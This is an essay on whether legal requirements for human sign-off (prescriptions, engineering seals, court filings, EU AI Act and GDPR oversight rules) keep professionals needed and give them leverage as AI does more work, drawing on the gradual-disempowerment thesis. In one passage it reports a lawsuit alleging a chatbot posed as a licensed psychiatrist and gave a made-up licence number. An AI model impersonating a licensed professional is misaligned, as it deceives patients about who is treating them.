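# Legally required human sign-off and whether it preserves people's leverage as AI takes over work

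## What would it mean for a required signature to give people leverage?

A sign-off mandate is a legal rule that makes an act unlawful or legally ineffective unless a human performs it, approves it or answers for it. Such rules govern prescriptions, audits, court filings and commercial flights, and lawmakers wrote many of them long before software could do any of the work. Now that AI systems can do a growing share of it, some people hope the rules will keep physicians, lawyers, pilots and engineers necessary, and so let them keep some bargaining power.

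Prescriptions in the United States show how such a rule works. Suppose an AI system reads a patient's record and drafts a prescription for a sedative that federal law classes as a controlled substance, choosing the drug, strength, quantity and directions. The draft has no legal effect. *Electronic Prescriptions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a prescriber's agent enter the data, but "only the registrant may sign", meaning a practitioner registered with the government to prescribe such drugs. The prescribing software must display the details and then require two of three proofs of identity from the practitioner: a password or similar secret, a fingerprint or other biometric, and a physical device. Completing that step is the signature. The software may not send an unsigned prescription to a pharmacy, and a practitioner who lets someone else use the device can lose the registration.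 Under a companion rule, *Purpose of issue of prescription*, the prescription is effective only if an individual practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose. For prescription drugs in general, the federal statute published on govinfo requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and a drug that a pharmacist dispenses without one counts as misbranded.

In this example, the software has done nearly all the work that required medical knowledge. The physician's part may take only a few seconds, but the patient can't get the drug without it.

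Three kinds of rules can put a human in that position. Licensing rules reserve certain acts for people who hold a state licence, as prescription law does. Human-oversight duties require an organisation to have a person who can monitor, override or stop an automated system, or who takes part in its decisions. Liability rules determine who pays or faces punishment when something goes wrong, which gives organisations a reason to keep someone who will answer for the result.

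### Leverage, employment and pay

Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something others need. In the classic account, *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power is a property of a relation between two parties and that it "resides implicitly in the other's dependency". He wrote this as Pab = Dba, meaning that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises the more B wants what A controls, and falls the more easily B can get it elsewhere.

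In these terms, a hospital depends on its physicians to the extent that it wants prescriptions and can't get them elsewhere. A capable AI system gives the hospital another source, so the physicians lose power even though they are as skilled as before and the hospital still wants prescriptions just as much. A sign-off mandate counters this loss by making the alternative source unlawful. Emerson listed four ways to rebalance an unequal relation, one of which is to deny the stronger party its alternatives. His example was organised labour, where workers act together so that the employer has nobody else to turn to.

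The signer also depends on the employer. Emerson measured a party's advantage as its power over the other party minus the other party's power over it (Pab minus Pba). A physician with heavy debts and only one possible employer may therefore lose every argument with the hospital, even if the hospital can't operate without the physician's signature.

Employment is therefore poor evidence of leverage. A job shows that someone finds it worthwhile, or obligatory, to pay a wage, but if the employer can fill the post by the next morning, a threat to quit has little force. High pay is not much better as evidence, since it can come from custom, regulation or a ruler's wish to prevent unrest. People with modest pay and common skills have sometimes had a great deal of leverage. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a history of workers' movements since 1870, distinguishes marketplace bargaining power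 from workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low, or when they can live for a while without wages. They have workplace power when a stoppage at their position would disrupt work elsewhere. The assembly line reduced marketplace power by making craft skills obsolete and letting employers hire people with no industrial experience, but it increased workplace power because a small number of well-placed activists could now halt an entire plant.

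That history is probably the best precedent for the hope that required signatures will give people leverage. AI may make medical knowledge plentiful while the law still requires every prescription to pass through a physician. But the parallel is weak in one respect, because a stoppage on the assembly line spread through the way the machinery fitted together, while an unsigned prescription goes unfilled because pharmacists and software vendors obey a rule.

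### The worry about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why it matters whether physicians can still refuse. It argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the systems have also needed people in order to function. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems run without people.

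States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to that need. Even dictatorships have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Firms have needed workers, and the wages they paid turned those workers into customers. Labour receives around 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, organisations that keep people will be outcompeted by those that replace them. States and firms will then need people less, and many of the deliberate controls will weaken as a result. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage because a strike puts no pressure on employers who don't need the strikers' work.

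On this account, income support does not remove the worry, because a state funded by taxes on AI companies no longer depends on its citizens, who depend on it for income.

Silver's history supports the first half of the thesis, that people gain rights when states need them. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, industrial warfare made workers essential in the factories and at the front, and states expanded their rights to secure their loyalty. This history does not show that people lose rights once they are no longer needed. For that half, Kulveit and colleagues turn to rentier states, which rely more on oil or similar revenue than on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong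 about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spread oil income widely, and the mistake obscures how a population can be comfortable and still have little say. Kulveit and colleagues call the AI version of this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle even to meet basic needs. A law that preserved physicians' salaries but left them unable to refuse anything would be compatible with relative disempowerment.

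The thesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the thesis and similar scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

The labour market has not yet shown general displacement either. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee scored US occupations by how much of their work AI could do at successive stages, from early chatbots to agents, and compared the scores with employment from early 2023 to mid-2026. Occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose jobs overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of added exposure. The fall was mostly in office and customer service work and among people without a degree. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had already held such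 jobs, so it is more likely that fewer entered than that employers laid more off. Dominski, Boes and Lee do not claim that AI caused the change. Exposure in healthcare rose little over the period, so we can learn almost nothing from these figures about what happens to a licensed profession once AI can do most of its work.

### Need by law and need by fact

If only a few hundred people in a country can perform an operation, hospitals need them whatever the law says, but that need ends when more people, or machines, learn to do it. A legal mandate can keep people needed after the shortage ends. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a class of jobs that keep a human even where AI could technically do the work, because the law demands someone accountable or because the consequences of failure would be too serious. In its example, the company audit, AI can draft the numbers,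 but only a human chartered accountant can certify the accounts. Indian motor law has a similar effect on fully driverless cars because it requires a driver in effective control, however well the software drives. The paper adds that formal approval points may become more important in regulated work as AI becomes more capable, because there is more for someone to approve.

In *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2026) generalises the point. A client with a superintelligent AI lawyer would still need a human attorney to file the motion in court. He argues that engineers tend to overlook such requirements because they assume that intelligence is what the rest of the economy lacks. Rinehart writes about limits on how far AI will transform the economy, and he does not claim that the people the law still requires will gain bargaining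 power.

In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey of recent US legislation, Khan (2026) reports that unions and labour advocates regard laws requiring a human in the decision as a vital protection against job loss, but that some researchers think such laws may be only for show. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that in high-stakes fields, where AI output is cheap to produce and hard to check, people will still have work as "liability underwriters" who absorb the risk of rare, hidden failures. That would give someone a reason to pay them, but it doesn't establish that they could refuse the risk and demand something for accepting it.

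Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, though they may be important steps toward something more durable. This is because each rule means losing some of the value AI could have produced, and the greater the loss, the more people can gain by circumventing the rule.

Requiring a human signature by law is attractive because advances in AI can't by themselves remove the requirement. But a legislature can repeal it, a regulator can waive it, and a court can read it narrowly. If people are needed only for their signatures, a walkout stops the work only as long as the authorities enforce the requirement against everyone who wants to continue without them. Workers whose skills are needed, such as surgeons, have more secure leverage because a vote can't produce replacements.

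Legal need can also cover only a very small part of a job. To build their scores, Dominski and colleagues had a language model split each occupational task into several parts. Preparing a tax return breaks down into gathering documents, computing income, entering data, reviewing the result, talking to the client and authorising the return for submission. A rule that requires a person only for the authorisation allows software to do the rest. Most licensed professionals currently have both kinds of need, legal and otherwise, supporting their position, so their current influence is an unreliable guide to how much they would keep with legal need alone.

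### Six conditions

For a sign-off mandate to preserve leverage, and not merely a job title, six things have to hold.

1. The rule covers the work. Prescription law reserves the issuing of the prescription. It does not follow that the law also reserves taking the history, suggesting the diagnosis or answering the patient's questions afterwards, and people whose work falls outside the rule get nothing from it.

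2. The human affects the outcome. A physician who approves every draft unread still has, on paper, the power to stop one. But a threat to refuse has to be credible, and a reviewer who never disagrees, or whom a manager can overrule, will have trouble making it so. Such a reviewer also gives patients little reason to defend the requirement.

3. The rule requires enough people. If one physician can sign for a thousand patients a day, a health system needs few physicians. Those few might be powerful, like the activists on Silver's assembly line. The worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, concerns whole populations, and a small guild of signers could use its position for itself.

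4. The signers can refuse together. A single refusal sends the draft to the next physician in the queue. Emerson's remedy was coalition, which turns many replaceable individuals into one party that nobody can replace. Small groups may find this easier than large ones, so it pulls somewhat against the need for numbers. It also leans on other laws: Silver notes that workers' organisations have historically relied on a legal right to form unions and on employers' duty to bargain with them.

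5. The work cannot go around them. In Emerson's terms, any alternative source reduces dependence, and a mandate closes only the alternatives within its reach. A company may move the activity to a jurisdiction with no such rule, or recast it in law as something the rule does not mention. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage.

6. The rule survives. Utah has already granted licensing waivers for AI prescription renewals, and Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state's own medical board wants the pilot stopped. Here the hope risks running in a circle, because people need political power to defend the rule that is supposed to preserve their power.

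## Which work does the law reserve for licensed people?

In the United States, most licensing rules are state statutes, and they tend to share a structure. A medical practice act defines the practice of medicine, typically as diagnosing or treating disease, prescribing drugs, or offering to do any of these. It forbids anyone without a licence to practise, and violators can face an injunction, a fine or prosecution. Its requirements for a physician's licence include a medical degree, supervised training and passing scores on examinations. It also sets up a board, usually with a majority of physicians, that can reprimand licence holders and suspend or revoke their licences. The rules for lawyers and engineers are similar, although in most states the highest court controls admission to the bar.

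Software can't earn a degree or complete a residency, so it can't qualify for a licence, and a board has no licence to revoke. Whether the ban on unlicensed practice applies to software is less clear, because the statutes forbid "persons" to practise and software is not a person. Companies usually count as persons, so the dispute is about whether a company practises medicine when its chatbot offers a diagnosis. According to an alert on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, practice acts are usually technology-neutral, and a tool that recommends treatment or gives diagnostic impressions can trigger them.

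In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a made-up licence number. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) explains that using this act, rather than suing for negligence or consumer deception, lets the state seek an injunction without first proving harm to a patient. No court had ruled on the claim by the middle of the year. The state would have a much harder case against a chatbot that gave the same advice but disclosed that it was software.

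### Physicians

The law reserves prescribing more securely than any other part of medicine. Each state decides who may prescribe, and all of them allow physicians to, as well as nurse practitioners and physician assistants within limits that vary. Pharmacists then check for a valid prescription.

Several states have recently passed laws that reserve medical titles and licences for humans. In 2025, Oregon barred nonhuman entities from using nursing titles. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers to imply that an AI system holds a health care licence, and licensing boards can seek injunctions against violators, according to the law firm Akerman. Delaware went further with House Bill 191, which the governor signed on 23 April 2026. According to the American College of Radiology, it prevents AI agents from holding licences as physicians, physician assistants or nurses.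 The Delaware General Assembly's text of the bill also denies them titles such as "Doctor" and "Registered Nurse".

These laws change less than they seem to. Delaware's requirements for a medical licence already ruled out AI systems, so the main effect of its law is to stop a board from loosening those requirements for software on its own initiative. Oregon's House Bill 2748 restricts titles and doesn't reserve any work, so it doesn't stop a company from offering software that does much of what a nurse does, as long as the company calls it something else.

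Mental health laws have done more to reserve the work itself. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes an Illinois act under which only a licensed professional may conduct therapy. The professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, or let it generate a treatment plan unless a licensed professional reviews and approves the plan. The rule on treatment plans is a sign-off mandate. The act does not apply to physicians. Nevada prohibited AI systems from providing mental health care in 2025, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states with restrictions. Those restrictions rest largely on the power to license therapists.

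States have passed far fewer laws on AI in medical care outside mental health. Manatt Health found that 27 states introduced 46 bills on AI in clinical care in 2026, but only six states had enacted any by mid-year, and most of those laws concerned therapy. A broader Texas law from 2025 lets practitioners use AI to suggest a diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient and review the records it creates. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB2993* (2026) would forbid physicians to let AI prescribe unless they keep full control of the prescription and responsibility for it. For most medical work, then, the legal barrier to an AI physician is still the state's older medical practice act.

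Courts have treated an insurer's decision that care is medically unnecessary as a medical decision, and Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) reports that some regulators think software that makes such decisions could be practising medicine without a licence. By mid-2025, six states had laws requiring a clinician to review a claim before an insurer rejects it. Most of these laws let insurers use AI to approve claims faster, so insurers need a clinician only for refusals. If clinicians stopped work under such a law, they would delay denials but not approvals, which would suit patients but give the clinicians an unusual kind of leverage over the insurer.

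The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, wants the line drawn more firmly. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). In March, AMA members had proposed a resolution seeking model legislation against substituting AI for physicians in prescribing and against independent licences for AI "providers". A framework followed in August with the message that physicians can't be replaced (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026), and in November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. None of this binds legislatures, and bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created such a licence.

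### Lawyers

Lawyers' equivalent of the practice act is the rules against unauthorised practice of law. These generally prohibit anyone without a licence from applying legal knowledge to another person's circumstances, and breaking them is a felony in some states.

Representation in court is the clearest example. Individuals may argue their own cases, but only a lawyer may argue someone else's. US courts have long required companies to appear through a lawyer because a company can't show up in person. The lawyer who files a company's case takes on duties to the court by signing the papers. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant in traffic court what to say through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he could face prosecution.

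Outside court, it is unclear which legal work is reserved for licensed people. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how quickly institutions adopt it, argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that unauthorised-practice rules slow the spread of legal AI. Nobody knows whether a given tool breaks the rules, and the penalties include fines and criminal liability, so cautious providers limit what their tools do or don't offer them. They also argue that rules against outsiders owning law firms add to the delay, because these rules discourage the large, centrally run businesses that might use AI best.

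The main example is debt collection. US lawsuits over consumer debts grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 percent of defendants lose by default because they never respond. New York offers a check-box form for responding, but few defendants would know that one of the boxes, "laches", is a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court, on free-speech grounds, to protect them from prosecution. It won an injunction, but an appeals court set it aside because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. An AI tool that explained the form would face the same risk.

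LegalZoom, which automates documents such as trademark filings, has had to defend itself against claims of unauthorised practice in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey since 2011. Curl and colleagues present this as evidence that the rules deter innovation. It is also evidence that the rules have limits, since LegalZoom paid some customers, changed parts of its business and kept operating. In Texas, a federal judge ruled in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases from a user's answers, amounted to unauthorised practice. Within months the legislature exempted software that clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

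Even where the rules restrict AI, lawyers may gain little leverage. Most of the debtors who default were never going to hire a lawyer, so they would lose nothing they had expected to get if lawyers withheld their help. The companies that sue them, however, need lawyers in court and can more easily afford them.

### Engineers

Engineers approve final drawings by signing and dating them and adding a seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. For many kinds of structure, building departments require sealed plans before they issue a permit.

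On paper, the conditions for using an engineer's seal are stricter than those for signing a prescription. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". The model law that the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying writes for the states defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Its companion rules forbid engineers to seal plans outside their competence or plans prepared outside their responsible charge, a practice known as plan stamping. A physician can lawfully adopt a draft that has only just appeared on the screen, provided the medical judgement is sound, but an engineer can't just review a stranger's finished design and seal it.

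An AI system's design may or may not count as the engineer's own supervised work, depending on what the engineer did. In 2024, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an example in which an engineer used AI-assisted software to draw plans for groundwater infrastructure and sealed them after a cursory check. The client then noticed misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to the software but concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. If state boards enforced that reading, engineers would need substantial time and knowledge to sign a design, and firms would find it harder to have only a few engineers do the sealing.

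But the rule doesn't apply to most engineers. Most states have some form of industrial exemption, which lets engineers design products for the manufacturer that employs them without a licence. Many states have also exempted utilities. The people who design cars, appliances and phones mostly work without a seal, and their employers can hand the work to AI without breaking engineering licence law, although product-safety rules still apply.

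Massachusetts narrowed its exemption after September 2018, when excess pressure in gas lines north of Boston caused explosions and fires that killed one person. The National Transportation Safety Board faulted the gas company's engineering plans, which the state had not required a licensed engineer to approve. By the end of that year, the state had begun to require such approval for gas work. The board later urged 31 other states to end similar exemptions.

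### Where the reservation stops

In all three professions, the law reserves work most effectively when the client needs something with legal effect and an outsider (a pharmacist, judge or building official) checks for the licence first. Nobody makes that check when a client only wants an answer.

Unauthorised-practice law tries to separate information, which anyone may give, from advice about a particular case. Explaining what laches means is information, while telling a debtor to tick the box for it is advice. The distinction worked well enough for printed guides, which can't respond to the reader, but a chatbot can start with a definition and reach a recommendation two questions later. Curl and colleagues cite some legal scholars who would treat such tools like paper guides to court procedure, and others who object that an AI isn't a person who can exercise legal judgement.

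The client is free to act on the answer in any case. People need no licence to treat their own minor ailments, write their own wills or represent themselves in court. AI lets people do more for themselves, and only the supplier might face legal action. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that consumers already rely on AI for therapy, tax preparation, legal services and financial advice.

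New York legislators have tried to close this gap. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes a state Senate bill that would bar a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give any substantive response that would be unauthorised practice if it came from a human. The bill would also let people sue. It covers companies that own, operate or deploy the chatbot but exempts developers that only license the technology to them. A Minnesota bill would prohibit AI from performing licensed activities more generally. Such laws would protect more of the professions' work, but they would also take answers away from people who can't afford a professional.

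The law also doesn't reserve work done inside organisations for licensed people. A law firm may let software research a question and draft a contract, as clerks and paralegals always have, as long as a lawyer supervises and answers for the result. A company's own managers can negotiate its contracts without a licence.

### How many workers need a licence

About a fifth of US workers need a licence for their job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* shows that 21.6 percent of employed people, or roughly 35 million, held a licence in 2025. That slightly overstates how many need one, because the survey includes people who don't use their licence at work. The Bureau's *Credentials*, which measures what jobs require, puts the share at 19.1 percent for 2023.

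| Occupation group | Employed in 2025 (millions) | Share with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 10.4 | 71.3% |
| Legal | 1.9 | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 9.5 | 48.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.7 | 19.1% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.2 | 17.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.4 | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.7 | 6.4% |

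The figure for engineering reflects the industrial exemption, though the group also includes architects and drafters. Office work has almost no such protection, and that is where Dominski and colleagues found much of the fall in young workers' employment.

A licence also doesn't usually give its holder the power to approve anything. Nearly all hairdressers and bus drivers need one, as do about two-thirds of nursing assistants, but their licences control who may do the work by hand. Licensing bus drivers doesn't in itself oblige the operator to have a driver. That takes a separate rule, like the one requiring two pilots in an airliner. About 9 million people, less than 6 percent of the employed, hold licences in healthcare, law, architecture or engineering, and many of them are nurses and technicians who can't prescribe or sign off on the work of others.

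### Why states license occupations

The usual justification for licensing is that clients can't judge the work. Curl and colleagues call legal services "credence goods", whose quality is hard to assess even afterwards, because a client who wins may have won despite the lawyer. A minimum standard can keep out dangerous practitioners whom clients wouldn't recognize. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from midwifery. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared US states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent.

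The economist George Stigler offered a less flattering explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each member of an occupation gains a lot from keeping competitors out, while each customer loses only a little, so only the members organise. The AMA's history fits both explanations. According to the Wikipedia article *American Medical Association*, it raised medical standards in the nineteenth century through control of education and licensing, then frequently lobbied in the twentieth to restrict the number of physicians.

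In 2013, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that workers with a licence earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Later studies that controlled for more factors find a smaller gap, and part of any gap could exist because licensed workers are better at their jobs. Licensing boards have also acted directly against competitors. North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held most of the seats, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, mostly after complaints about their low prices. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practitioners isn't immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

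*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing, 2016) comes closest to the case of AI, because it examines nurse practitioners, capable workers whom the law allowed to do more without a physician. Where only physicians could prescribe controlled substances, physicians earned more and nurse practitioners earned less. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, and no difference was found in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Reserving an act by law can therefore raise license holders' income even when others are able to do the work. Patients paid more without any measurable gain in safety, which gives them a reason to support legislators who want to relax the rule.

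## What do human-oversight laws ask a person to do?

Nobody needs a licence to refuse a loan, reject a job applicant or stop a welfare payment, so licensing law doesn't keep a person in those decisions. Human-oversight duties cover some of them. Most of these duties apply to the organisation that builds or uses an automated system, and they differ widely in how much they leave for a person to do.

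### Approving and intervening

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human roles by their place in the chain of causes that leads to a decision. A person in a constitutive role is part of the chain, and the process can't produce a decision without them. A person in a corrective role is outside the chain, and can prevent, change or override the decisions that the system produces by default. The paper compares the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

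A small change in design can turn one role into the other. Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much authority the machine has. On this scale, a computer that acts only if a human approves sits one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a difference in kind, because a human who does nothing blocks a decision that needs approval but lets through one that is only subject to veto.

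Suppose a bank's software assesses 10,000 loan applications overnight. If the law requires a loan officer to approve each loan, the officers can stop all lending by staying at home. If the law requires only a supervisor who can step in, the loans go out even if the supervisor does nothing, though the bank may still need to have one.

Corrective roles can also be quite distant from individual cases. Someone may read the system's logs once a week and adjust its settings, or set limits in advance on what it may do. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow, though nobody then handles individual cases.

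Baum and Laux judge oversight by its effectiveness, and they don't rank the constitutive role higher on that measure. A clerk whose approval is required but who clicks "approve" on everything provides no oversight, while a trained supervisor with a working stop control may prevent serious harm. Leverage depends on what stops when people withhold their work, so a law can protect borrowers or patients well and still give its overseers almost no leverage.

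### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly creates corrective roles. It covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

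- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't oblige the overseer to use these powers in each case. A recruitment system could rank thousands of applicants without anyone intervening and still comply.

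The article makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist. Here the human role is constitutive, because the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and those are probably the main uses of the technology.

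Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

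If all of a deployer's overseers resigned, it would break Article 26 by running the system without any, so overseers acting together would have some leverage. That leverage is weak, because the Act sets no minimum number of overseers per system or per thousand decisions, and a deployer could get through a walkout with a few trained managers.

None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments adopted in July 2026 delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws regulate is now 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Once the requirements apply, regulators can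 fine companies that ignore them, but the European Commission has withdrawn a companion directive that would have made it easier for injured people to sue.

### Decisions "based solely" on software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to requiring a person to take part in each decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Automatically refusing an online credit application is the standard example.

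A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The company then needs staff only for the people who object.

A company that fits none of the exceptions can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm the software's decision, since the decision is then arguably not based "solely" on automation. Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the employee's review counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. But Article 22 itself contains no such test, and an applicant can't easily find out how long the reviewer spent on the file. Baum and Laux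 think a perfunctory approval could satisfy the wording of Article 22, and that effective oversight under Article 14 may therefore protect people better.

The EU Court of Justice made the manoeuvre harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A German lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Had the court counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

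After this ruling, having a bank employee nominally make the decision no longer takes the score outside Article 22. Some of the gap remains, because a lender can say that it treats the score as one factor among several. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most of its customers used the score this way. The ruling also doesn't oblige anyone to employ more loan officers, since a credit agency can look for an exception that lets it keep scoring automatically.

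Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so companies must now include a person in fewer decisions. For most personal data, a company may let software alone make significant decisions if it informs people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Where a person is required, they must do more than under the old wording, because the Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer who rubber-stamps decisions doesn't count. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

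In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the EU version as well. Its draft would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

### Clinicians and insurance claims

US states have mostly written oversight duties for particular decisions, especially an insurer's refusal to pay for care. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) describes a California law that forbids health plans and insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary, and requires a licensed physician or other licensed health care professional to decide. The statute also requires that clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history, which makes it harder to comply by just clicking a button.

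Laws that other states passed in 2025 differ in how far they let insurers rely on automated systems to deny care, a question similar to the European argument over "solely". Nebraska forbids making an algorithm the "sole basis" for denying care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer may be able to comply by adding a clinician who nearly always agrees with the algorithm. Texas forbids using an automated system to "wholly or partly" make such a denial. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent medical judgement.

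Under the California and Arizona laws, the clinician's role is clearly constitutive, because the insurer can't lawfully issue a denial until a clinician acts. But federal law largely shields a health plan from state insurance rules if the employer funds it directly, and such plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

### California's four health care bills of 2026

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about AI in health care, AB 1979 and SB 503, and vetoed two others, AB 2575 and SB 903. The vetoed bills would have done more to strengthen the human's position in the decision.

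AB 1979 concerns clinical decision support systems, AI tools that make predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026), providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement when such a system informs a patient's care. A clinic could probably meet that duty even if its staff followed nearly every recommendation, so this part of the law creates a corrective role. Azra Bihorac's post *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) notes that the law also bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licence holders. That makes a person necessary, but only for work that licensing law already reserved, and much will depend on how courts interpret "independently".

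SB 503 requires developers and health care providers to look for AI systems that could harm patients through bias based on characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce that risk. It doesn't require anyone to approve anything. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* adds that developers must document a system's limitations and how they tested it, information they have generally been unwilling to share. A clinician with access to this information would have better grounds for disagreeing with the software. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

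The final text of AB 2575, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from punishing workers in direct patient care solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, issued citations and sued. If a patient sued, a company that developed, selected or deployed a system could not have escaped liability by arguing that the clinician's failure to override it broke the chain of causation. An earlier version, summarised by CalMatters (2026), would also have let staff ask for a list of the systems in use and an explanation of how they produce their outputs, but legislators dropped those provisions.

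A coalition representing physicians, hospitals and health plans opposed the bill. The coalition warned, in a letter published by the California Hospital Association, that health care workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override the software without review, which could harm patients. That overstates the authority the final text would have given them. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except for policies that required them to defer to the software.

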